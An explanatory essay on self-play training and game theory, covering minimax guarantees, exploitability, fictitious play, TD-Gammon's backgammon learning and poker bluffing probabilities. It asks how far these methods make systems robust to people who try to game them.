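# Self-play as a way to make learning systems robust to people who try to game them

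## What self-play is and when it protects against any opponent

Self-play is a way of training a learning system against copies, past versions or jointly trained counterparts of itself. Training changes the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. Two policies play a game many times, a learning algorithm makes the choices that led to wins more likely, and the changed policies play again. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned partly this way in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program made the method famous in the 1990s. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among its later uses.

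Some researchers hope that self-play can also make systems hard to game. Gaming a system means changing one's behaviour to get a better result from it in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applications by how many words they share with the advertisement. An applicant pastes the whole advertisement into the margin of a CV in white type, where no human reader will notice it, and rises to the top of the list without being any better qualified. Computer scientists call the study of such cases, in which people alter what a scoring rule can observe about them, strategic classification. Part of the employer's difficulty is that the software is a frozen system, meaning that it no longer learns, while applicants can take as long as they like to learn what it rewards.

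Self-play is appealing because it searches for hostile strategies before people do. Designers can guard against tricks they think of or that past users have tried, but new ones still get through. In self-play, the opponent is a learner rewarded for beating the system. It can play millions of games before the public uses the system, and the system trains against each weakness the opponent finds.

Hammar and Stadler (2020), in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, applied this reasoning to computer networks "to automatically harden the defense" without having experts write the defender's strategy. Their simulated network has four nodes: the attacker's computer, a target that holds data, and two machines in between. Each node has a score from 0 to 9 for its defence against each of four types of attack, and another for detecting intruders. In each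 round, the attacker either scans a node, which reveals its defences, or raises the strength of one type of attack on it by a point. If the attack exceeds the matching defence, it captures the node and exposes its neighbours. Otherwise, the attacker may be detected, with a 10% chance for each point of the node's detection score. The defender, who cannot see how far the attack has got, raises one defence or detection score by a point. The attacker wins by capturing the target, and the defender wins by detecting the attacker. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1.

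Both policies started from random play, with no examples of real intrusions. Where training stabilized, the attacker had learned to scan for a weak point and then strike it, and the defender had learned to identify threats and anticipate where the next attack would fall. Hammar and Stadler judged these strategies similar to human ones, but no human attacker took part. Whether a policy trained this way would work against an opponent it has never met is a separate question, which has an exact answer for one class of games.

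### The minimax theorem and exploitability

The answer comes from a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928. It concerns two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss, where each side has a finite number of moves. Here u(p, q) denotes the average amount a player with policy p wins per round against a player with policy q.

Suppose the first player has to reveal p in advance. The opponent will then pick whichever q hurts most, and the best the first player can secure is the maximum over p of the minimum over q of u(p, q). Now suppose the opponent has to reveal q instead, so that the first player secures the minimum over q of the maximum over p. Hearing the other side's plan cannot hurt, so this figure is at least as large. When players must name a single definite move the two can lie far apart: in rock-paper-scissors, with a point for each win, whoever reveals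 a move loses 1 and whoever hears it wins 1. Von Neumann showed that the gap closes completely once policies may choose at random with set probabilities:

max over p ( min over q u(p, q) ) = min over q ( max over p u(p, q) ) = v

The number v is the value of the game. A player whose policy attains the maximum on the left gets at least v on average, whatever the opponent does.

A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium when no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is also a policy with the best worst case, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) explains. This makes self-play interesting as a defence, because in these games two copies that have each stopped finding ways to improve against the other have also found the policy with the best worst case.

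Many games treat both players alike, so that u(p, q) = −u(q, p). Swapping the players then turns v into −v, and v has to be 0. In a symmetric game of this kind there is a simple measure of how far a policy falls short. The best response to p is the policy that does best against p when p stays fixed, and the exploitability of p is what a best-responding opponent wins from it per round:

e(p) = max over q u(q, p)

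Exploitability is never negative, since the opponent can always play a copy of p and break even. It is zero exactly when p is an equilibrium strategy. (In games whose value is not zero, one subtracts what the equilibrium would allow anyway.)

The designer of an equilibrium strategy therefore does not need to predict which mistakes people will make or which tricks they will favour, because the inequality holds for every q, including strategies that nobody has thought of yet. A frozen system can also, in principle, withstand opponents who keep learning. Whatever mixture an opponent plays in a given round, and however much she has learned from earlier ones, her expected winnings in that round are at most zero, and so is her expected total over any number of rounds. This holds even if she has read the policy's code, as long as she cannot see in advance the random draw that picks the move.

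The guarantee applies to the average score. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability will often be several points up or down after 100 rounds (the standard deviation is about 8), but their expected score is zero against any opponent.

Hammar and Stadler's results also show the need for randomness. When they trained an attacker or a defender against an opponent that followed a fixed rule, the learned policies were deterministic or nearly so, with one action for each state. When both sides learned together, every policy that settled was a random mixture, giving significant probability to several actions in the same state. Being predictable does no harm against a fixed opponent, but an attacker who is also learning can find a way round a defence that always does the same thing.

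### Rock-paper-scissors in numbers

If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest, for a gain of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would break even, always playing scissors would lose 0.25 a round, and no mixture of the three would gain more than always playing paper, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. If the player instead chooses each move a third of the time, every possible reply wins a third of the rounds and loses a third. This is the only policy in the game with an exploitability of 0.

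The simplest form of self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, so win rates against the previous version would look perfect, even though every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst the game allows. Zhang and colleagues explain that training against the latest copy works in transitive games, where a strategy that beats B also beats everything that B beats, but can cycle in games where strategies beat one another in a ring.

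George W. Brown's remedy was to respond to the average of the opponent's past play instead. He published this method as "fictitious play" in 1951. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces it to Brown's short RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). In each round, a player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response. Brown had the players take turns, while most later authors let them move at the same time.

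Let both players open with rock, move simultaneously, and stay with their current move when two moves look equally good. They play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on, each run three rounds longer than the one before. The cycle is still there, but the averages behave quite differently from the individual moves:

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
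|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.300 |
| 109 | 25.7% | 33.0% | 41.3% | 0.083 |
| 9,964 | 34.2% | 32.5% | 33.3% | 0.008 |

After 10 rounds, for instance, the average of past play is 60% scissors, 30% paper and 10% rock, so the best reply is rock. The mixture then drifts towards one third each of rock, paper and scissors. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that this procedure approaches the value of the game in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whether the players move in turn or at the same time.

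In fictitious play, the average strategy over all rounds becomes safe, but an opponent who knows the procedure can work out the move it selects in any one round. UCLA's lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* include an exercise on this point. Two players each choose one of two options. If both choose option one, the first player wins √2; if both choose option two, the first player wins 1; if they differ, nobody wins anything. An equilibrium strategy secures the first player about 0.59 a round. If the first player best-responds to the record of past play and the opponent knows it, the opponent can predict every choice and hold the first player to zero in every later round. Someone who wants the protection of fictitious play therefore has to deploy the average of the training run, with fresh random draws, rather than the last version.

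Convergence can also be slow. In the table above, exploitability falls tenfold when the number of rounds grows about a hundredfold, as expected when the error shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that rate for rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger games built on the same ring, provided both players start alike. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that it holds for all zero-sum games, but Wang, in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), built a game with ten moves per player in which the error shrinks only like the cube root of 1/t. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the root can be arbitrarily high. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed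 a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the error shrinks like the k-th root of 1/t. With 76 moves, k is 8, and a tenfold improvement takes a hundred million times as many rounds. These games were built to converge slowly, and ordinary ones may well converge faster, but Robinson's theorem alone gives little idea of how long convergence will take.

Other procedures do better on small games. Double oracle, for example, keeps a list of policies and repeatedly solves the game exactly among those on the list, then adds a best response to the solution. When Zhang and colleagues run it on rock-paper-scissors starting from rock, it adds paper, then scissors, and then solves the three-move game. The solution is to play each move one third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. Its descendant for large games, policy-space response oracles, uses reinforcement learning (training by trial,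 error and reward) to find the responses. For that method to reach an equilibrium, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the solver must compute exact equilibria and the learner must find exact best responses. Finding exact best responses is rarely possible with neural networks.

### What the guarantee costs

A policy that is safe against every opponent can miss chances to exploit a weak one. Against someone who always plays rock, playing each move a third of the time wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, however long the game lasts, while always playing paper would win every round. But any policy that profits from the rock player's habit can be beaten by some other opponent. For example, playing 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors gains an average of 0.25 points a round against the rock player, but loses 0.25 a round to anyone who switches to scissors.

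An equilibrium strategy gives up less in more complex games, because weak opponents make mistakes that lose them points even against it. To measure this, Timbers and colleagues had a policy very close to equilibrium play an ordinary, easily exploited reinforcement-learning agent in two small games of hidden information. The policy won 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have won in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, and 87% in liar's dice. Giving up the rest is usually acceptable for a system meant to resist gaming, but a system meant to get the most out of ordinary, unsuspecting users would need a different strategy.

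The guarantee holds only if the game has two players with exactly opposed interests, training reaches an equilibrium, and the simulated game includes every move the real opponent can make. A real deployment may not meet these conditions.

### More than two players, or interests that overlap

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but in a game with three players, two of them may be able to gain by changing together. Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, the odd one out gives each of the others a point. If all three choose at random, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them agree to say heads every time, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses an average of 1 point a round. Treating the other two as a single opponent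 shows that no strategy can guarantee the third player a smaller average loss.

When players' interests partly coincide, self-play can settle on an equilibrium that fails against opponents who follow a different one. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and a population of copies might settle on either. A car that learned to keep left with its copies would be dangerous in a country that keeps right. Training may also never reach an equilibrium. In Berger's example, two players who want to match each other's choice start out mismatched, both switch at once, and mismatch again. Berger also recalls that Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three moves per player in which the averages of fictitious play never settle. Zhang and colleagues add that with many players and mixed interests, computing an equilibrium is intractable in general, and that choosing among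 equilibria remains a problem.

An equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another outcome. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects serve 7 years each if both confess and 2 years each if both lie. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess. Policies that each learn to minimise their own sentence will tend to reach it.

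Much gaming happens in mixed settings like this. The employer with the CV software and a well-qualified applicant both want the software to recognise good candidates, and their interests differ only over how it ranks the applicant against others. If the employer trained the software as though every applicant were trying to harm it as much as possible, it might learn to discount signals that honest applicants send.

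### Rough equilibria and situations that training never visited

A computer can tabulate everything in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors. In a large game, a neural network has to generalise from the positions it has seen, and in self-play these are mostly positions that arise when both sides follow the current policies. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), even slight overfitting or too much similarity among the training positions can disrupt both the coverage of the game and the convergence of the policy. The designers of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play, countered this with deliberate exploration, small training steps and a very large number of games.

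A hostile opponent has no reason to keep to the positions that self-play covered in training. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, to play Go until it beat two older programs in every game. They then froze it and trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker found a highly effective exploit, and giving AlphaZero more time to search only delayed the discovery. The attacker did not pass until the board was almost full, and when both sides then passed, it won in a position that AlphaZero's network had rated a certain win for AlphaZero. The team's best guess was that AlphaZero had seen boards like this only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten that they led to a loss. The exploit depended on a technicality of computer scoring, since human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game.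 But that scoring was part of the game being tested, so the weakness was real under those rules.

A rough equilibrium would matter less if designers could measure how rough it was. A policy with an exploitability of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 a round to any opponent, which many designers would accept. But computing the exact figure means going through the whole game. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em poker, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version (about 10^160) or Go (about 10^170). Designers can instead train an attacker, as Timbers and colleagues did, and see how much it wins. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more. Their chess experiment shows how easily a good result could be misread. The attacker learned to beat a version of AlphaZero from early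 in training but failed against later versions. They attributed the failure to the attacker, which had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against those versions.

Results against other programs are also a poor guide to how exploitable a player is. The reinforcement-learning agent that Timbers and colleagues used in Leduc poker had trained for 100,000 games, but it was still slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. A best responder's winnings, added across the two seats, were 4.78 against the agent and 4.74 against the random player.

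Sometimes training does not settle, even roughly. Hammar and Stadler drew opponents from a pool of past policies, a usual precaution to keep each side from adapting too closely to the other's latest version. In their two scenarios with strong initial defences, the attacker's win rate steadied after about 1,000 rounds of training. In the scenario where every node started out weak, the win rate swung more and more widely as each side overreacted to the other's last change. Hammar and Stadler note that no one has formally proved that this kind of self-play converges. Robinson's proof covers players who compute exact best responses to a complete record of past play, not neural networks that adjust to each other a little at a time. Stopping training at an arbitrary point in the weak-node scenario would have left a defender suited to one recent attacker and possibly useless against others.

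### Moves that the simulation lacks

The maximum in the definition of exploitability covers only the strategies that exist in the game. If real opponents can use other strategies, zero exploitability in the simulation does not limit how much they can win.

Some children play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors (both fall in) and loses to paper (which covers it). If a player in this game still chooses rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each, an opponent who always chooses the well wins two thirds of the rounds and loses one third, gaining an average of a third of a point per round. The policy was perfectly safe in the original game, but with the well added it is more exploitable than the lopsided policy with 50% rock was in the original. More training on the original game would not have helped, because its list of moves did not include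 the well.

Hammar and Stadler's attacker can scan a node or strengthen one of four kinds of attack. It cannot trick an employee into revealing a password or wait six months for a careless software update. They acknowledged the gap between their model and a working network, and left for future work realistic infrastructures, a wider set of actions that would cover long intrusions, and policies detailed enough to deal with actual protocols and software.

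For gaming, this condition is probably the hardest to satisfy, because gaming by definition exploits something the designers did not intend, and the same designers write the simulation. If the simulated job applicants can change only the visible wording of their CVs, self-play may produce software that copes with every possible choice of words, but the software will never train against applicants who hide text by making it white.

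## Backgammon: Tesauro's program and why it worked

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, sometimes had his checkers program play both sides of the board, and found this especially useful early in its learning. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up several measures, such as the advantage in pieces. Samuel supplied the measures, and the program learned how much each should count. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of play could make a program better at checkers than the person who wrote it. His 1967 follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported that a greatly improved version still could not outplay the masters.

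Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, applied self-play to backgammon in the early 1990s to test temporal difference learning, a method with little theory behind it for problems of this size. He was not proposing a defence against gaming, and he wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that even strong play was not the reason he built the program. His work is still relevant to gaming because the program later played some of the best human players, who could adjust to it.

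In backgammon, two players roll dice to move 15 checkers each around a track of 24 points, in opposite directions. The first player to take all their checkers off the board wins. Two or more of a player's checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there, but an opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the start. A player who finishes before the opponent has taken off any checkers wins a "gammon", which is worth double.

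Backgammon is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent. It would not need to pick moves at random, because both players see the whole board. But the game has more than 10^20 positions, far too many to find such a strategy by going through them all.

### How the network learned

The network in Tesauro (1992), *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, received each position as 198 numbers. Of these, 192 described the 24 points, with four per colour at each point showing whether one, two or three checkers stood there and how many more than three. The other six gave the number of checkers waiting to re-enter after a hit, the number already off the board, and whose turn it was. These inputs fed a middle layer of up to 40 units, which fed four outputs estimating the chances that White or Black would win, with or without a gammon. Unlike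 Samuel, Tesauro gave this network no measures of what makes a position good.

The learning rule is easiest to follow with a single output, P(t), the network's estimate at step t that White will win. After each move, the rule, called TD(λ), changes the network as follows:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [P(t+1) − P(t)] × [sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × ∇P(k)]

Here w is the list of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The learning rate α, which Tesauro set at 0.1, controls the size of each change. The first bracket is the difference between two successive estimates. The gradient ∇P(k) gives, for each weight, how much the estimate for the position at step k would rise if that weight rose slightly. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. Tesauro set it at 0.7.

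Suppose the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after a move. The rule treats the later estimate as more accurate and adjusts the weights to raise the estimate for the earlier position. It applies the same correction at 0.7 of full strength to the position before that, at 0.49 to the one before that, and so on back to the start of the game. When the game ends, the actual result (1 if White won, 0 if Black won) replaces the next estimate. Information about who wins therefore enters at the last position and spreads backwards over many games.

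To choose a move, the program scored the position that each legal move would produce and took the best one for the side to play. The same network played both sides, so every change to the weights changed both players. The weights were random at first, so the play was too, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of steps, compared with 50 to 60 between competent people. Within a few thousand games, the program had learned to hit exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocking points, though Tesauro had expected this version to serve only as a baseline for more sensible approaches.

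Tesauro then compared self-play with learning from people. He trained identical networks on more than 15,000 positions in which a human expert had marked the best move, teaching them to score that move above the alternatives. Both kinds of network played 10,000-game tests against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program typical of commercial software. The best self-play network, after 200,000 training games, won 66.2%, while the best expert-trained network won 59.4%. Tesauro estimated that a good intermediate human player would beat Gammontool about 60% of the time and an expert about 75%. When the two networks played each other for 10,000 games, the self-play network won 55%.

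The tests against Gammontool made the self-play network look better than it was, because they didn't measure how well it played races. Once the two sides had passed each other and only a race remained, Tesauro let Gammontool's rule finish the game for both. The self-play network had learned racing rather badly, and chose the right move in only about 65% of racing test positions.

### Games against human experts

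For the versions that played experts, Tesauro added inputs from Neurogammon, his earlier program trained on expert games. These described features human players consider important, such as the strength of a blockade. The resulting program, TD-Gammon, therefore combined self-play with human knowledge of what to look for. According to the conference version of Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, a network with these inputs won 73% of its games against Gammontool after more than 300,000 games of self-play. It then lost an all-day match to Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion, by 18 games to 13.

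Tesauro later gave the results in points, which count gammons and raised stakes:

| Version | Human opponents | Games | Program's net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | Several top players, including two former champions | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

In the last of these sessions Robertie trailed until the final game. He thought the difference between version 2.1 and the best human players was at most a few hundredths of a point per game, and that the program's steadiness would make it the favourite in a long session.

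The samples are so small that a few lucky rolls could have created or erased any of these margins, since one gammon at a doubled stake is worth 4 points. The opponents also differed between versions, and version 2.0 added a search that considered the opponent's possible replies, so longer self-play cannot account for all of the improvement. The scores do show that by version 2.1 the program was hard for a world-class player to beat. Robertie was better placed than most to find a weakness because he had played version 1.0 and published an analysis of the program in 1992, although the program had changed by the time he played it again.

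The clearest change in human play was that experts began to copy TD-Gammon. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of making a valuable point next turn. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers as the better move. After Robertie published the program's analysis, a few players tried the split in tournaments and did well, and within a few years slotting had almost disappeared.

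That analysis relied on rollouts, in which a computer plays out each candidate position thousands of times with different dice and compares the results. When TD-Gammon plays both sides, a rollout measures how well a move works between two copies of the program, so a blind spot in the program could distort the result. Tesauro acknowledged that imperfect play might make rollouts inaccurate, but said experts had found them reliable in practice. The tournament successes are better evidence for the split because they came against people.

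### Tesauro's warnings and the positions people might steer for

Tesauro's 1992 paper described two ways self-play might go wrong. First, a network could settle on a self-consistent but inferior strategy. Suppose a network rates a certain kind of position as lost and avoids it. It then gets little practice in such positions, plays them badly when they arise, and loses, which confirms its low rating. Tesauro thought this danger was small in a pure race, where the best move hardly depends on what the opponent does, and more serious in the full game.

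His second warning was that a network trained on its own play would meet different positions against players with other styles. He saw a possible sign of this in an early experiment on the very end of the game, where he could calculate the exact chances of winning. The network's estimates for positions in its own games kept getting more accurate with training. But on test positions from games Tesauro had played himself, its choice of moves peaked after several tens of thousands of games and then got worse. The difference in positions may have been the cause, but Tesauro also suggested that the learning rule might be responsible, since it rewarded accurate estimates, which don't always lead to good moves.

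Two kinds of position that require planning many moves ahead seemed especially hard for the networks. In a prime-against-prime position, each side has trapped some of the other's checkers behind a prime, which is a row of blocked points. In a back game, a player who is far behind in the race holds points deep in the opponent's home area and waits for a late chance to hit.

Tesauro saw the networks trained on expert moves get into trouble in these positions. They had learned to build blockades as the expert did, but could not evaluate the complicated positions that followed. The self-play networks ran and attacked instead. Tesauro suggested that a self-play learner "will learn to handle whatever situations are brought about by its own strategy". But the situations in a real game also depend on the opponent's strategy. A person who wants a back game can keep checkers behind, and a program that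 seldom chooses such positions may have had little practice in them.

By the time of TD-Gammon, back games were probably not an easy way to beat the program. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, compared it with JellyFish, a rival neural-network program. According to *The neural net backgammon programs*, a web page last updated in 2001, he found TD-Gammon stronger in back games and battles between primes. He also told Tesauro that TD-Gammon's judgment in complex positions was better than his own.

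Woolsey found weaknesses in the program's play in simpler positions, where a person can calculate the odds. One arises when the program has to bring checkers home past an anchor, a point that the opponent still holds in the program's home area. A human opponent could aim for such positions by keeping an anchor as long as possible, but would usually gain little, since the plausible moves in them differ little in value.

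The doubling cube may have given opponents more to exploit. A player can propose to double the stakes, and the opponent must accept or concede the game at the current stake. Tesauro left doubling out of the training and later fed the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Those estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more. This hardly affected the choice of moves, because the candidate positions were similar and the errors largely cancelled out. But the decision to accept a double depends on how good the position actually is. Woolsey found that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon. An opponent who knew which positions these were could have doubled there and won more on average. Self-play could not correct the habit because the training games did not include doubling. Tesauro's accounts of the matches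 give scores and expert opinions, but do not describe anyone trying to exploit this weakness or steer the program towards an anchor.

### Was it the learning method or the game?

Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair, computer scientists at Brandeis University, suspected that much of the program's success came from backgammon itself. To test this, they kept a network much like Tesauro's, with 20 middle units, but replaced his learning rule with mutation and selection (*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, 1998). They began with a "champion" network whose 3,980 weights were all zero. In each generation, they added random noise to the champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two networks played each other. In their first version, a challenger that won more than half the games became the new champion.

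Play improved quickly and then fell back to a mediocre level, because lucky challengers kept replacing good champions. To fix this, Pollack and Blair had the networks play games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the order of play reversed, and moved the champion only 5% of the way towards a successful challenger. They also required challengers to win a larger share of games as training went on: 3 out of 4 at first, 5 out of 6 after 10,000 generations and 7 out of 8 after 70,000. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

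When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same settings, only one of the ten players was competitive. In the other runs, the standard for challengers had risen before enough of them were succeeding, which slowed progress further. Pollack and Blair then raised the standard only when more than 15% of challengers had succeeded over 1,000 generations. With this rule, all ten players were competitive, although none quite matched the original. The best player they evolved won about 45% of its games against PUBEVAL, and they judged it to be about as strong as Tesauro's 1992 networks.

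Tesauro's *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) showed that it was not. He ran his old networks through the same test, and they won 50.7% of games with 10 middle units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. The fair comparison is between his 20-unit network, at 55.7%, and theirs, at 40–45%. He put the gap at 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their procedure, his best result was 41%. The weights had stayed so small that the network was in effect adding up separate scores for each feature of the board, without learning how the value of one feature depends on the others.

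The experiment therefore shows that self-play can produce a passable backgammon player even with a very crude learning method. But most of the improvement needed to reach expert play was still missing, so the result does not show that Tesauro's method contributed little.

Pollack and Blair attributed the success to backgammon itself, which keeps self-play from getting stuck. In many games, two copies can settle into a narrow routine, such as always playing for a draw, so that neither exposes the other's weaknesses. Backgammon has no draws, and the dice keep pushing play into new positions. The lead can also change hands until late in the game. To measure this, they took positions from games between copies of their final champion and played each one out 200 times. As long as the two sides could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%. Almost every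 move could still affect the result, so the network could learn from it. They doubted that randomness alone would be enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early lead in that game tends to grow.

Tesauro had also credited the dice with widening the range of positions. He warned that in games without dice, self-play might explore only a small part of the game and produce a "horrible strategy" that looked sound when played against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. People later learned to beat a superhuman Go program.

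The explanation is plausible, but neither side tested it directly, for example by training the same network on a version of backgammon with less chance. Pollack and Blair's measurements came from one champion playing itself, and they conceded that stronger players might see fewer reversals. Dice also leave a gap in a program's resistance to gaming, because they vary the positions it reaches in self-play but both copies still use the same strategy. A run of bad rolls may push a copy into a back game now and then, but a human opponent can aim for one in every game and play it well.

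### Choosing the training opponents

Susan Epstein's experiments with Hoyle, a game-learning program, dealt more directly with which opponents a learner should face. *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (Epstein, 1994) found that a program directing its own training could overlook important situations, and that adding variety through random choices did not reliably prepare it either. Epstein recommended broad experience of play at many levels, whether the game provided it or the trainer introduced it.

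The randomness of the dice may have helped in backgammon because it varies the positions while both players keep trying to win. An opponent that moves at random also produces unfamiliar positions, but many of them result from blunders a capable player would not make, and the learner does not see how a strong player would continue.

Pollack and Blair's results give some support to matching opponents to the learner's level. They trained networks against fixed champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of their original run. Networks facing the weakest champion learned quickly at first and then slowed, while those facing the strongest started very slowly. Networks that trained against their own current champion did better than those trained against any of the fixed ones, because their opponent improved along with them. Pollack and Blair added that a fixed opponent's weaknesses can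 bias what the learner learns, whereas in self-play the opponent's weaknesses may disappear as training continues.

Epstein found "lesson and practice" training particularly effective. It alternated short sessions against an expert with longer sessions of self-play. The expert brought up situations that the program might not have reached alone, and self-play gave it time to work out how to handle them. For a system that people will try to game, this training would help most with strategies that the experts already know.

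## Poker: programs against professionals who adapt

Unlike backgammon players, poker players hold private cards, and their bets reveal something about those cards. If a player bets only with strong hands, an attentive opponent will fold whenever she bets, and her best hands will win very little. A poker program therefore has to act partly at random, and self-play has to find the right probabilities. Between 2015 and 2019, professionals played three such programs for days or weeks, with prize money that rewarded finding weaknesses.

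### How often to bluff

Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot, and one player is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or a hand that is certain to lose. Only she knows which it is. She can bet 1 chip, or she can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, her opponent can call by matching the bet, or fold and let her have the pot.

If one in three of her bets is a bluff, an opponent who calls wins 2 chips a third of the time (the pot and her bet) and loses 1 chip the rest of the time, for an average of

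(1/3)(2) − (2/3)(1) = 0

Folding also earns 0, so the opponent cannot do better by calling more or less often. The bettor reaches this ratio by betting all her winning hands and half her losing ones, which earns her an average of 0.75 chips a hand whatever the opponent does. If she never bluffed, an opponent who noticed would always fold, and she would make only 0.5. She would also make 0.5 if she bluffed with every losing hand and the opponent always called. The opponent has to randomise too. Calling half the time makes a bluff worth (1/2)(1) − (1/2)(1) = 0, while calling less often would make every bluff profitable.

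The right share of bluffs rises with the size of the bet. It is n/(2n + 1) for a bet of n times the pot, or 48% when the bet is ten times the pot. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (Ganzfried, 2015) describes a version of this game in which the bettor can choose any amount up to all her chips. In equilibrium she bets everything or nothing, even if she has to risk a million chips to win one.

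### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A real hand of poker contains many such decisions, and the right probabilities for each depend on how the player would have acted with any other cards she might hold. Most strong poker programs have found these probabilities with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

Two copies of a program start by playing at random. After a simulated hand, the algorithm goes back to each decision that one copy made and works out what every available action would have earned against the other copy's current policy. It then updates a running total for each action, called its regret:

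new regret = old regret + (value of the action − average value of the copy's current mixture)

When the copy next reaches the same situation, it ignores actions with negative regret and chooses among the rest in proportion to their regret. This rule is called regret matching. (If no action has positive regret, the copy chooses at random.)

For example, suppose a copy facing a bet first folds, calls or raises with equal probability, and these actions are worth 0, 2 and −1 chips. Their average is 1/3, so their regrets are −1/3, 5/3 and −4/3, and next time the copy always calls. By then the other copy has learned to bluff less, and the three actions are worth 0, −2 and −4. The copy's average is now −2 because it always called, so the regrets change by 2, 0 and −2. The total regrets are then 5/3 for folding, 5/3 for calling and −10/3 for raising, so the copy will fold half the time and call half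 the time. The full algorithm also weights each change by how likely the deal and the other copy's play are to lead to that situation.

The method is practical because it keeps a separate total for every situation. Leduc poker, the miniature game in which Timbers and colleagues tested their agents, has only 288 situations that a player can tell apart, but more than 10^86 complete policies, each of which fixes an action for every situation. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that if the regret in each situation is small, no complete policy would have done much better.

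In a two-player zero-sum game, this is enough to bring the average policy close to equilibrium. Let w be the first copy's average winnings per hand over the whole run, p̄ its average policy and q̄ the second copy's average policy. Suppose neither copy could have gained more than a small amount ε per hand by playing one fixed policy throughout. Then no policy averages more than w + ε against q̄, so the value of the game is at most w + ε. Likewise, p̄ averages at least w − ε against any opponent. This puts p̄ within 2ε of the best possible guarantee, and ε shrinks towards zero as the copies keep playing.

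### Limit hold'em, where the guarantee holds

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the others, over four rounds of betting. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of every bet. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb), where the big blind is a forced bet at the start of each hand. A professional typically hopes to win about 50 mbb from a weaker opponent.

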